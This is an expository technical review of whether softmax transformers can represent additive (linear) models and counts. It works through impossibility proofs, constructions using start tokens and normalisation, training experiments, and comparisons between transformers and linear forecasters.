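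An average accounts for all five outputs. The mean of 2.5 and −2.6 is −0.05, close to the observed 0.0, and repeating a single word leaves the mean unchanged. Leemann and colleagues base their surrogate model, SLALOM, on such averages.

### Averages keep proportions and lose totals

Repeating a single token is a special case of a more general limit. Suppose a text contains $n_a$ copies of token $a$ and $n_b$ copies of token $b$, whose scores before softmax are $s_a$ and $s_b$. The total attention weight on the copies of $a$ is

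$$\frac{n_a e^{s_a}}{n_a e^{s_a} + n_b e^{s_b}} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{n_b}{n_a}\,e^{s_b - s_a}}$$

The counts appear only as the ratio $n_b/n_a$. If we double both counts, the total weight on each kind of token stays the same, and so does the average of their value vectors, whereas a sum would double.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, use this to prove that a transformer with neither positional encodings nor a causal mask can't count. They compare the sequences "10" and "1100". In the first layer, all the 0s receive the same update, as do all the 1s, and both updates depend only on the ratio of zeros to ones. That ratio is the same in both sequences, so the updated vectors are too. The second layer then starts from the same two kinds of vector in the same ratio, and the argument repeats at every layer. The model therefore ends with identical representations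 for "10" and "1100", although the second sequence has twice as many ones.

The pair "10" and "1100" is a weaker test of additivity than repeated copies of one token, because an additive model also gives both strings the same output if 1 has a weight of +1 and 0 has a weight of −1. With a causal mask, decoders with more than one layer can also separate the pair, whereas repeated copies of one token remain indistinguishable at any depth. A one-layer decoder can't separate the pair because its last position averages over the whole sequence. In a deeper decoder, the positions of "1100" hold averages over one, two, three and four tokens after the first layer, and these averages occur in different proportions from those in "10".

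Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that, without positional encodings, their transformer gives the same output for any two strings that contain each symbol in the same proportion. For example, it gives the same output for "a" and "aa", since both consist entirely of $a$'s, so it can't recognise strings with an even number of $a$'s. They also show that it can recognise strings with more $a$'s than $b$'s, since this depends only on proportions.

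A linear model with no offset predicts the positive class when the sum of a text's token weights is above zero, which is exactly when their average is above zero. A transformer that computes the average can therefore predict the same class as the linear model for every text, even though its log odds are wrong for most texts. So high agreement on labels is poor evidence that a transformer has learned an additive relation.

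This agreement disappears when the additive model has an offset $b$. With $b$ = −5 and a weight of 2 for "superb", the additive model gives −1 for two copies of the word and +1 for three, so the predicted class changes. A transformer without positional embeddings returns the same output for both inputs, so it must put them in the same class.

### Counting

Counting is an additive model with a weight of 1 for the token to be counted and 0 for all others. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) proves that transformers cannot count without positional embeddings. If any sequence is written twice in a row, the correct count of its last token doubles, but the output of an averaging layer stays the same. The paper also notes that this problem does not arise when computing the fraction of tokens that match the last one.

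Real language models have a causal mask and positional information, so these proofs don't apply to them directly. Averaging can still make counting hard, because adding one token changes an average over $n$ tokens by only about $1/n$. Barbero and colleagues consider two sequences that are identical except that one repeats the last token once more. They prove that the final representations of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, assuming that the effect of positional encodings fades with distance. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so at some length the two representations become the same.

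Barbero and colleagues measured this in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked it to count the ones in a sequence of ones, then added another one and compared the last layer's vectors for the two sequences. At about 50 digits, the difference was near the limit of numerical precision. When they gave counting tasks to Gemini 1.5, a larger model from 2024, its errors grew quickly with length, and its most common answer by far was 100. They suspect it was estimating rather than counting. The wrong answers alone don't prove that averaging was the cause, since a model may split a row of digits into tokens in unexpected ways.

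### The same limit in graph networks

The difference between averages and sums also matters in graph neural networks, which update each node by adding or averaging its neighbours' vectors. In *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) compared the two methods on multisets, which are collections that can contain an element more than once. They proved that a mean can't distinguish multisets that contain the same elements in the same proportions, but a sum can give every multiset up to a fixed size its own vector if the network first transforms the elements suitably.

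Xu and colleagues also tested this on two datasets of Reddit graphs in which every node starts with the same features, much like a text made of one repeated word. Networks that took means scored 50.0 per cent on the two-class task and 20.0 per cent on the five-class task, no better than guessing. Otherwise similar networks that took sums scored 92.4 and 57.5 per cent. When they gave the averaging network each node's number of neighbours as an input, its accuracy rose to 71.2 and 41.3 per cent, which closed only part of the gap.

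Softmax attention takes a weighted mean, and it loses the totals in the same way if its weights depend only on the tokens' content. The formula for $a$ and $b$ shows this, although Xu and colleagues did not analyse attention.

They also point out that a mean separates inputs as well as a sum does when features are varied and rarely repeat. This limits how far the impossibility proof applies to ordinary text. If no token occurred twice, different sets of words could have different averages, and a large enough feed-forward network could in principle convert each average into the correct sum of weights. The proof rules out an exact match because some inputs with different sums have the same average. For other inputs, the obstacle is learning that conversion.

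## Does the impossibility proof cover transformers as they are built?

The impossibility proof mostly does not cover transformers as they are built. It compares two inputs of different lengths, each made up only of copies of one token, and requires all the copies to have the same vector. A model that always receives the same number of tokens never receives such a pair. BERT doesn't either, because it puts a start token before every text and adds a position vector to every embedding. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out positional embeddings is a simplification but argue that it makes no practical difference, though some short constructions suggest that it does. These constructions also show what a transformer needs in order to compute a sum, which is a better guide to its behaviour than the impossibility result.

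### A fixed number of tokens

Suppose every input has exactly $n$ tokens. An attention head whose query matrix is zero gives all tokens the same score, so each gets the weight $1/n$. If the value of token $t$ is the single number $w(t)$, the head returns the mean of the token weights. Since $n$ never changes, the classification head can have it built in as a constant factor:

$$b + n\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

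This is exactly the additive model with position-independent weights, and it needs no positional embeddings. If $n$ = 10, the offset is zero and "superb" has a weight of 2, ten copies of the word correctly give 20. The proof reached a contradiction only because it also required the same model to return 2 for a single copy.

Adding a position vector to each embedding doesn't let a head with uniform attention give every token its own weight at each position. The value vector is a linear function of the embedding, so the value at position $i$ is $u(t_i) + c_i$, where $u(t_i)$ depends only on the token and $c_i$ only on the position. A change of position therefore shifts the weights of all tokens by the same amount. For example, the head can't make just one particular token count at position 1 and ignore it at position 2 while leaving the other tokens' weights unchanged.

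Several heads with unequal attention can do this. Let head $h$ give position $i$ the weight $\alpha_i^h$, whichever token stands there, and let $u_h(t)$ be its value for token $t$. The sum of the heads' outputs gives token $t$ at position $i$ the weight

$$w_i(t) = \sum_h \alpha_i^h\, u_h(t)$$

With two positions, one head might use the attention weights (0.8, 0.2) and another (0.2, 0.8). If a token has the value 4/3 in the first head and −1/3 in the second, its total weight is 1 at position 1 and 0 at position 2. In general, $n$ heads with linearly independent attention patterns can produce any table of position-dependent weights. In a two-layer model, the first layer's feed-forward network can instead compute $w_i(t_i)$ at each position, and the second layer can average the results.

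Tables with a fixed set of columns are the clearest practical case. A transformer for such data usually has one token per column, and the token's vector identifies the column as well as its value. Each column can therefore contribute its own term to the average. If the term is a non-linear function of the column's value, a feed-forward network has to compute it before attention averages the columns. The encoders that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict age always receive 72 tokens, so the impossibility proof does not cover them. They may still not be additive, but someone would have to test them to show that.

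The sum is exact only while all the columns are present. Suppose three columns contribute 1, 2 and 3, and the model returns 6. If we remove the third column's token, the head averages 1 and 2 to get 1.5, and the fixed factor of 3 makes the output 4.5 instead of 3. If we instead replace the token with one that contributes 0, the output is 3. An additive model can therefore look additive or not depending on how an explanation method deletes a column.

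Text models can also have a fixed input length if they pad every text with empty tokens and let those tokens receive attention, as in the one-layer model of Lopardo and colleagues. Most text models mask the padding, so the number of tokens in the average varies with the length of the text.

### A start token before every input

When the length varies, the model needs some record of it, and a start token can provide one. Take a head with uniform attention over the start token and the $n$ tokens of the text. Let the start token have the value vector $(1, b)$ and every other token the value vector $(0, w(t))$. The head returns

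$$\left(\frac{1}{n+1},\ \ \frac{b + \sum_i w(t_i)}{n+1}\right)$$

Dividing the second number by the first gives the additive model. If $b$ = 0 and "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, three copies give 1/4 and 1.125, for a ratio of 4.5. Two copies give 1/3 and 1, for a ratio of 3. Deleting a copy therefore lowers the ratio by exactly 1.5.

With a start token (CLS), the tokens are no longer all the same, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply. The start token's share of the average falls from 1/3 to 1/4 when we add the third "perfect", so the average changes with the number of copies. Leemann and colleagues treat CLS as an ordinary token in their analysis, so their proposition also requires correct outputs for inputs without CLS, which BERT does not receive in normal use. In their own experiments, they put CLS before every BERT input.

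GPT-2 can run without a start token, but it adds a learned vector for each position to the embeddings, and these vectors can serve the same purpose as a start token. If the first coordinate of the value vector is 1 at position 1 and 0 everywhere else, the last position's averages are $1/n$ and the weight sum divided by $n$.

Some kinds of positional information don't help, however. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) describes relative positional encodings, which add a position-dependent term to the attention scores. Rotary encodings, common in recent language models, rotate the queries and keys. Neither changes the value vectors, so copies of one token still average to the same vector at every layer, whatever the attention weights. Layer normalisation doesn't change this, because it treats each position separately. The impossibility proof therefore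 extends to these models if they have no start token, although Leemann and colleagues don't discuss this case. With a start token, the construction above works for rotary encodings, since zero queries still give uniform attention.

*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) uses the same form of storage in a proof about what softmax transformers can compute. Its transformers have a start token and a causal mask but no positional embeddings. At position $i$, uniform attention stores the number of earlier or current tokens with some property, divided by $i+1$. Every attention layer also stores $1/(i+1)$. A sum of such counts, each multiplied by a token weight, is a linear model of the text.

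Yang and Chiang also handle standard layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and rescales the vector. They store each number together with its negative, so the mean is already zero. Normalisation then multiplies every stored number at a position by the same factor, which leaves their ratios unchanged.

### Can a feed-forward network do the division?

In an appendix, Leemann and colleagues accept that a feed-forward network could in theory use positional embeddings to distinguish texts of different lengths. They argue that no realistic network could do this well enough to represent a linear model, because it would have to invert the softmax for every possible text. With about 30,000 tokens in the vocabulary and up to 1,024 tokens in a text, the number of possible texts has more than 4,500 digits. They cite a bound from learning theory on how many input–output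 pairs a two-layer network can represent, which is about 35 million, ignoring constant factors, for a feed-forward network of BERT's size, with 3,072 hidden units. They conclude that positional embeddings can be neglected.

The weak point is that the bound limits how many inputs a network can handle when any output may be chosen for each of them. A sum of weights follows a simple rule, which can be right for far more inputs than it has parameters. A linear model with 30,000 token weights gives the correct sum for every one of those texts, although the same counting argument would imply that it cannot.

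The start-token construction also leaves the network very little to invert. Because attention is uniform, the network only has to divide one number by another and doesn't need to recover the individual attention weights. The division is the same whether the vocabulary has ten tokens or 30,000.

In exact arithmetic, a network smaller than BERT's can do the division without error. Write $x = 1/(n+1)$ and $y$ for the two averages, so that the required output is $(n+1)y$, and let $C$ be the maximum number of tokens. For each $k$ from 1 to $C-1$, choose a threshold $\theta_k$ between $1/(k+2)$ and $1/(k+1)$, and use two hidden units to compute

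$$\max\bigl(0,\ y + M(x-\theta_k)\bigr) - \max\bigl(0,\ M(x-\theta_k)\bigr)$$

If $M$ is large enough, this difference equals $y$ when $x$ is above the threshold and 0 when it is below. For a text of $n$ tokens, $x$ is above $C-n$ thresholds, so subtracting all these differences from $(C+1)y$ leaves $(n+1)y$. With $C$ = 3, two copies of "perfect" have $x$ = 1/3 and $y$ = 1. This $x$ is above one threshold, so the network returns 4 − 1 = 3, the correct sum.

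Two more units pass $y$ itself through, for a total of $2C$. For texts of up to 1,024 tokens, that is 2,048 hidden units, and BERT has 3,072, so the number of units is not the obstacle.

The size of the numbers is a more serious problem. Near 1,000 tokens, $1/(n+1)$ and $1/(n+2)$ differ by only about one millionth, so $M$ has to be in the millions when $y$ is around 1. The network then has to recover a number near 1 by subtracting numbers of up to about a million from each other. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below a million are 0.06 apart, and the rounding errors of many units add up.

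This comparison with the appendix is reasoning from the construction, not a published result. It leaves out layer normalisation and shows only that suitable parameters exist. Leemann and colleagues also support their argument with experiments on unmodified models, and a construction can't refute those results.

### Predicting the class without dividing

A classifier that only has to name the more likely class can skip the division, because a sum and the same sum over $n+1$ have the same sign. A start token makes this work even when the additive model has an offset. In the earlier example with an offset of −5 and a weight of 2 for "superb", the second average is −1/3 for two copies and +1/4 for three, so its sign gives the right class.

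Yang and Chiang compare counts in this way, without undoing the division. Counts are whole numbers, so two different counts still differ by at least $1/(i+1)$ after division. The transformer also stores $1/(i+1)$, so a feed-forward layer can use it as a unit. The layer caps every result at plus or minus half this unit, and layer normalisation then scales the capped value to +1 or −1. By combining such comparisons, a transformer can decide whether the brackets in a text of any length match. It counts opening and closing brackets and checks that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end.

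Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove that softmax transformers can go beyond weighted sums and decide any combination of inequalities between polynomials in the token counts. One example uses the product of the counts of "nvidia", "intel" and "deal" to detect texts containing all three words. These transformers have an end marker after the text but no positional encodings or causal mask.

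The end marker explains why this doesn't conflict with the result of Pérez and colleagues, whose transformer without positional encodings can't tell "a" from "aa". With a marker, the share of $a$'s is 1/2 in the first string and 2/3 in the second, so averaging gives different results for the two.

Jiang and colleagues use the ability to count in their proof that softmax transformers can simulate any computer program if they write out intermediate steps and the input repeats one token. The result extends to all inputs if the transformers also have relative positional encodings.

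All these results concern yes-or-no decisions. They show that a transformer can reproduce an additive model's labels, including the effect of the offset. But feature attribution usually explains the log odds or the probability, and to reproduce those, the transformer must get both the sign and the size of the sum right.

### What a sum costs

Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, measured what it takes to compute a sum in about the smallest model that can do so. A single head reads a text of spaces and letters, followed by a boundary token, and must count the spaces. The model has no feed-forward network, skip connection or positional encoding. Its prediction is a linear function of the head's output, rounded to the nearest whole number.

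Without a feed-forward network, the model can't divide. It can, however, make the softmax total almost constant by giving the boundary token nearly all the attention. Suppose the boundary token gets $\gamma$ times the attention of any other token, and the text has $n$ spaces and $m$ letters. With a suitable read-out, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{\gamma\, n}{n + m + \gamma}$$

This approaches $n$ as $\gamma$ grows, but never reaches it. Rounding gives the right count only when the error is below 0.5. For a text of 100 spaces, that requires $\gamma$ to be above 19,900, which gives the boundary token more than 99.5 per cent of the attention. For 1,000 spaces, $\gamma$ must be almost two million.

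The same method works for token weights. If $S$ is the sum of the weights of $n$ tokens, the output is $\gamma S/(n+\gamma)$. When $\gamma$ = 1,000, three copies of "perfect" give 4.49 instead of 4.5. With a large enough $\gamma$, a single head with a linear read-out can therefore approximate an additive model as closely as we like for texts up to a given length. For a fixed $\gamma$, the approximation gets worse as texts get longer, because the model moves from adding the weights towards averaging them. At $\gamma$ = 1,000, the output is 99 per cent of the sum for a text of ten tokens but only half of it for a text of 1,000.

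Both constructions produce useless heat-maps. With uniform attention the map is flat, and with a large $\gamma$ almost all the colour falls on a token without content. In both cases, a word with a weight of 2 gets no more attention than a word with a weight of 0, because the words differ only in their value vectors.

Shaffy and colleagues define the cost as the smallest limit on the length of every learned vector that still allows correct rounding for all texts of up to $L$ tokens. The table shows how this limit grows with $L$ for a model of fixed width. "Plain" normalisation has no learned parameters, and "learned" normalisation adds a learned factor and offset for each coordinate.

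| Attention | Layer normalisation | Growth of the required vector length |
|---|---|---|
| Without softmax | none | constant |
| Softmax | learned, after attention | $L^{3/4}$ |
| Softmax | none | $L$ |
| Softmax | learned, before attention | $L$ |
| Softmax | plain, after attention | $L^{3/2}$ |
| Softmax | plain, before attention | impossible beyond a maximum $L$ |

If the head adds up the weighted value vectors without dividing by a total, as in the first row, it counts exactly, and its parameters don't have to grow with the length of the text. The limitations in the other rows therefore come from normalising, either in softmax or in the layer normalisation.

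With softmax alone, the head's outputs for neighbouring counts differ by about $1/L^2$, so the read-out has to magnify the difference by about $L^2$. This factor is split between the space token's vector and the read-out vector, so each needs a length of about $L$.

Learned normalisation after attention reduces the magnification needed, which is surprising because it discards the length of the vector. Shaffy and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how softmax and layer normalisation distort the count. Let $r$ be the size of the spaces' contribution relative to that of the boundary token. Softmax divides by a quantity proportional to $1+r$, whereas layer normalisation divides by one proportional to $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ and cancels the softmax total. If $r$ is 0.1, the softmax divisor grows by 10 per cent and the layer normalisation divisor by only 0.5 per cent. The counts can therefore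 spread out further before they become uneven, and a magnification of about $L^{3/2}$ is enough. The learned factor and the read-out vector can each supply part of it.

The maximum length in the last row hardly matters at realistic widths, because it grows like $e^{\sqrt{d}}$, where $d$ is the model's width. For BERT's width of 768, this is about a trillion. This limit also disappears if the model can learn its query and key matrices, which Shaffy and colleagues held fixed in their main results.

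These rates don't carry over directly to BERT or GPT-2, which have feed-forward networks, skip connections and many heads. But a feed-forward network only moves the difficulty elsewhere. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai and colleagues used a feed-forward network after attention to recover a count. According to Shaffy and colleagues, that network's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input, has to grow with the range of counts. A general lower bound in the same paper implies that a transformer's Lipschitz constants must grow with the length of the text.

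In the start-token construction, adding a token to a text of $n$ tokens changes $1/(n+1)$ by roughly $1/n^2$, but the output has to change by the token's full weight. The function that turns the first change into the second must therefore get steeper as texts get longer.

Limited precision affects log odds less than it affects counts. If a model stores its averages in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, texts of 189 and 190 tokens have the same value of $1/(n+1)$, so the model can't use that number to tell the two lengths apart. But rounding changes each of the two averages by at most 0.4 per cent, so their ratio is within 1 per cent of the correct sum. For log odds of 4.5, the error is less than 0.05, provided that the network can divide accurately.

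Shaffy and colleagues suggest that one reason models fail on texts longer than those they trained on may be that longer texts need longer vectors. Training to length $L$ may produce vectors just long enough for $L$, and no arrangement of vectors of that size would work for much longer texts. They present this as a hypothesis about larger models, since their analysis covers only one attention layer.

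### Universal approximation

Yun and colleagues proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2020) that transformers with positional encodings can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded set of inputs. A sum of token weights is such a function, so this result seems to contradict the impossibility proof.

Distinguishing exact from approximate representation doesn't resolve the conflict, because even an approximation fails under the assumptions of the impossibility proof, as the example with up to ten copies of "superb" showed.

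The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about input length. Yun and colleagues fix the number of tokens in advance and allow as many layers as the approximation needs, whereas Leemann and colleagues require a single model to be right at several lengths. Without positional encodings, the theorem by Yun and colleagues still covers functions that treat all positions alike, including the sum. This agrees with the fixed-length construction, in which one layer was enough.

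The impossibility result therefore holds in full for softmax transformers that have no start token and receive positional information, if at all, only through the attention scores. It doesn't show that BERT or GPT-2 cannot represent an additive model, or that an additive explanation of them must be wrong somewhere. A sum is still harder for these models to compute than a weighted average. They can return a weighted average at any length with a simple linear read-out, but a sum requires either a division or a magnification that grows with the length of the text. Only experiments can show whether models learn to do either in training.

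## Do trained transformers learn additive relations from data?

The start-token construction shows that a model like BERT can add up word weights if its parameters are set correctly, but training may never produce those parameters. Leemann and colleagues therefore trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, all with their usual positional embeddings, on synthetic texts whose labels follow a known linear model.

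### Ten words with known weights

The texts use ten words, each with a fixed weight:

| Word | Weight | Probability of each word |
|---|---|---|
| "the", "we", "movie", "watch" | 0 | 1/6 |
| "good" | 0.6 | 1/15 |
| "best" | 1.0 | 1/20 |
| "perfect" | 1.5 | 1/20 |
| "ok" | −0.6 | 1/15 |
| "bad" | −1.0 | 1/20 |
| "worst" | −1.5 | 1/20 |

Text lengths follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 15 and a maximum of 30 words. Leemann and colleagues drew the words independently, added their weights to get the true log odds, and drew a positive or negative label with the corresponding probability. For example, "watch perfect movie bad" has log odds of 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so its label is positive with probability 0.62.

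After training, Leemann and colleagues gave the models texts that contained only the word "perfect", repeated a growing number of times. The true log odds rise linearly, from 1.5 for one copy to 15 for ten. Each of the three transformers returned almost the same value at every length, and more layers didn't help. Fully connected networks with two layers followed the linear increase, with some error. The researchers conclude that transformers fail to learn linear models.

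The result agrees with the impossibility proof, even though these models have position vectors and BERT also has a start token. But the test gives little evidence of how the models behave on texts like those they were trained on. Training texts contain "perfect" less than once on average, and only about three in a billion would consist solely of that word. The models were trained on 25,000 examples, which almost certainly included no such text.

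The labels would have helped little anyway, because they are positive 99.3 per cent of the time at log odds of 5 and practically always at 15. A model that confuses log odds of 5 and 15 therefore has almost no extra training loss. The test thus shows how each type of network extrapolates when the data don't determine the answer. A fully connected network needs an input of fixed size, such as a list of word counts. With counts as input, a linear model is one of the simplest functions it can learn, and the network tends to continue in a straight line beyond the training data, whereas a transformer tends to continue with an average.

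Longer training might also have changed the result. Leemann and colleagues used 16 times as many training examples (400,000) for an experiment on data generated by SLALOM, their surrogate model.

### The same models on ordinary texts

Another of their experiments is more informative about typical inputs. They drew 10,000 new texts from the same distribution, ran the trained transformers on them, and fitted three surrogate models to the resulting log odds. The linear surrogate has one weight per word, and the additive surrogate has one weight per word and position. The third, SLALOM, computes a softmax-weighted average of word scores. The table gives the surrogates' mean squared errors for the shallowest and deepest versions of each transformer.

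| Transformer | Layers | Linear | Additive, by position | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| BERT | 12 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| DistilBERT | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT | 12 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

The linear surrogate's error ranges from 0.20 to 0.51 across all 12 transformers. We can judge its size against the variance of the log odds. The word weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 0.373, so the true log odds of a 15-word text have a variance of 15 × 0.373 = 5.6, which is also the variance over all texts. If the transformers' outputs vary about as much, the linear surrogate accounts for 91 to 96 per cent of their variance. These models would then be close to additive on ordinary texts, which we would not expect from the flat lines for "perfect".

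Leemann and colleagues don't report the variance of the transformers' outputs, so this estimate is uncertain. If the variance were half as large, the share would fall to between 82 and 93 per cent.

A good linear fit also doesn't show that a model adds. Consider a model that ignores length and returns 15 times the average word weight. It is exactly right for texts of 15 words, and about 96 per cent of the texts have between 10 and 20. For a text of $n$ words with true log odds $S$, it is wrong by

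$$\Bigl(\frac{15}{n} - 1\Bigr)S$$

The squared error, averaged over the lengths in this dataset, is about 0.21. This is the lowest error a linear surrogate can reach, because none can describe this model better than the true weights do. A model that only averages would therefore look 96 per cent linear here, and its surrogate would do about as well as the best one in the table.

The SLALOM column helps to separate adding from averaging. SLALOM would describe the averaging model without error. For a model that adds, the linear error would be zero and the SLALOM error would be up to 0.20. One-layer BERT looks much more like an average, with a linear error of 0.26 and a SLALOM error of 0.07. One-layer GPT-2 is in between, with errors of 0.20 and 0.17. Both errors are larger for 12-layer DistilBERT, so neither form describes it well. These comparisons again assume that the outputs vary about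 as much as the true log odds. Texts with a wider range of lengths would give a clearer answer, because adding and averaging differ most when length varies.

The additive surrogate's errors are harder to interpret. Additive models include all linear ones, so the best additive fit can't be worse than the best linear fit on the same texts. Yet the additive surrogate did worse than the linear one for all 12 transformers, by 0.07 to 0.30. At least that much of its error must come from how it was fitted.

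There are two likely reasons. First, the additive surrogate has 300 weights, and some have little data behind them. For example, "perfect" occurs at position 20 in only about one text in 400. Second, Leemann and colleagues fitted the additive surrogate with LASSO, which pulls weights towards zero by penalising large ones, because the fit was numerically unstable without a penalty. The linear surrogate had no such penalty. The additive column therefore overstates how far the transformers are from additive models.

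### Counting without softmax

Counting is a simpler additive relation. Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023), in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, trained one-layer encoders on grids of coloured cells. Each cell is a token, and for each one the model has to return the number of cells with the same colour, or zero if the cell is in the background colour. The training grids ranged from 1×1 to 6×6.

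They compared a standard encoder with one that had no softmax or layer normalisation, then restored layer normalisation in each of its two places separately. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.5 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 31.1 | 30.8 |
| No softmax or layer normalisation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No softmax, normalisation after attention | 99.97 | 98.5 | 80.9 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
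| No softmax, normalisation after feed-forward part | 97.5 | 75.5 | 40.5 | 28.3 | 34.1 |

This test doesn't depend on unusual inputs, as the repeated-word test does. The standard encoder failed even on grid sizes it had trained on. The model without softmax or layer normalisation was still perfect on 100×100 grids.

The learned weights show how the model counted. In one example, each cell gave a weight of about 0.23 to every cell of its own colour and almost none to the others. Five blue cells contribute a total of 1.15, and the next layer only has to divide by 0.23 to get 5. With softmax, the total would be 1 for any number of blue cells, and Ouellette and colleagues point out that the feed-forward network would then have to multiply by the count, which it isn't given.

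They attribute the standard model's failure to softmax, which is plausible, but they never test softmax without layer normalisation. The modified models also replace the usual feed-forward network with a single linear layer. Layer normalisation alone is unlikely to be the cause, since the models that had it in one place learned the training sizes almost perfectly. The standard encoder, as described, also has no start token, so it is close to the case that the impossibility proof covers. An extra token that encoded the grid's size might have changed the result.

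Layer normalisation caused more errors on larger grids. Because it rescales each vector, the model has to encode a count in a way that can still be read after rescaling. The models learned to keep the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates near 0.001 on the training grids. On larger grids it often rose above that value, and when it did, the counts were usually wrong. Yang and Chiang's construction avoids the problem by storing $1/(i+1)$ next to each count, but these models didn't learn a solution like this in training.

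### Linear forecasts

Time-series forecasting is one way to test on real data whether transformers learn additive relations. A linear model predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past values, so a transformer that can learn such sums should be able to predict at least as well.

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared five transformers with three linear models on nine datasets, including electricity use, road traffic, weather and exchange rates. The simplest linear model is a single matrix that maps past values to future ones. NLinear subtracts the last observed value and adds it back at the end, while DLinear treats the trend and the remainder separately. On most datasets, the best linear model had a mean squared error 20 to 50 per cent below that of FEDformer, generally the strongest transformer.

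Zeng and colleagues gave the linear models 336 past time steps and the transformers only 96. They justify this by showing that longer inputs improve linear models but tend not to help transformers, and can even make them worse. The difference in input length still affects the comparison. On one dataset of hourly temperatures from electrical transformers, FEDformer beat a linear layer with 96 steps at all four forecast lengths, with an error of 0.376 against 0.400 on the shortest. On exchange rates, the linear layer was clearly better even with 96 steps.

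They also simplified Informer, another of the transformers, one stage at a time. Replacing its attention layers with linear layers reduced the error in seven of eight cases, and reducing the whole model to a single linear layer gave the lowest error in all eight. But on exchange rates, repeating the last value also beat every transformer, which suggests that a model can do well on this dataset by doing very little.

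Leemann and colleagues suggest that their proof may explain these results. The connection is weak, because the proof doesn't cover models that always receive the same number of time steps, as forecasting models do. Zeng and colleagues attribute the results to attention losing information about order. When they shuffled the past exchange rates, the linear model's error rose by 27 per cent, while the errors of the three transformers they tested hardly changed. But on the hourly temperatures, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73 per cent, so some transformers use the order when it is informative.

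### A sum that training misses

Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *SAMformer*, moved the question to synthetic data, where the right answer is linear by construction. Each input $X$ has seven series of 512 random values. The targets are 96 future values per series, computed by multiplying $X$ by a fixed random matrix and adding noise. The model is a small transformer in which each series is one token:

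$$f(X) = \bigl[X + A(X)\,X\,W_V W_O\bigr]W$$

Here $A(X)$ contains the softmax attention weights between the seven series. The model can easily represent the solution by setting the value matrix $W_V$ to zero, which removes the attention term, and setting $W$ to the matrix that generated the data. All the adding happens inside each token's vector, so the model only has to learn not to use attention.

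With 10,000 training examples, the model trained with the usual optimisers overfitted and did much worse on new data than the least-squares solution. Freezing the attention parameters at random values and training only $W$ helped, but the model still did worse than least squares. Ilbert and colleagues take this as evidence that the training of attention is the cause. However, the frozen model is an imperfect comparison. Its random attention term stays in the output and changes with the input, so in general no single $W$ can remove it for all inputs.

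Their remedy is stronger evidence. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current parameters $\omega$:

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} \mathcal{L}(\omega+\epsilon)$$

This favours solutions where small changes in the parameters hardly affect the loss. With SAM, the same transformer matched the least-squares solution. The architecture could therefore represent a perfect solution, but ordinary training had reached a poor one. In the counting experiment, by contrast, the standard encoder may have had no good solution to find.

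Softmax attention can also learn a linear method when the task suits one. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies models that receive example input-output pairs in the prompt and have to predict the output for a new input. Models with two softmax heads learned to imitate a step of gradient descent on a linear regression. Such a step averages over the examples, so this result doesn't show that softmax attention learns to add up token weights.

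### Forecasting since 2022

On real data, Ilbert and colleagues reported that SAM reduced their transformer's error by 17 per cent on average over eight datasets. With SAM, the transformer beat TSMixer, a model without attention, by 14 per cent, or by 5 per cent when TSMixer also used SAM. They conclude that simple transformers can again outperform other models.

But their comparison leaves out the linear models of Zeng and colleagues. Across the two papers' results, NLinear has the lower error in 20 of the 32 combinations of dataset and forecast length. The papers used different input lengths (336 and 512 steps), so small differences mean little. Still, better training seems to have brought this transformer roughly level with a linear model.

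Newer results also give no clear win to transformers:

- *OLinear* (2025) introduces a model based on linear layers and reports lower errors than both transformers and earlier linear models.
- *Transformer Modeling for Both Scalability and Performance in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) proposes a new transformer, but reports that TimeMixer, which has no attention, beat it on short-term forecasts.
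- In *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025), which forecasts temperature from other variables, a standard transformer had an error of 0.03 on the training data and 1.44 on the test data. NLinear's test error was 0.52.

The transformer in the temperature task had clearly fitted its training data, so its failure looks more like the overfitting in the synthetic experiment than an inability to represent the relation. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) argues that transformers also have representational limits. For series in which each value is a linear function of earlier values plus noise, it derives constraints on transformers that classical linear forecasters don't have.

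Pretraining on many other series may help. Ilbert and colleagues also list results for MOIRAI, a transformer that forecasts these datasets without having trained on them. Its medium-sized version had average errors 1 to 11 per cent above NLinear's on five datasets and 6 per cent below on weather, even though NLinear had trained on each dataset. *The Complexity Router* (2026) discusses whether pretraining on this scale answers Zeng and colleagues' objection.

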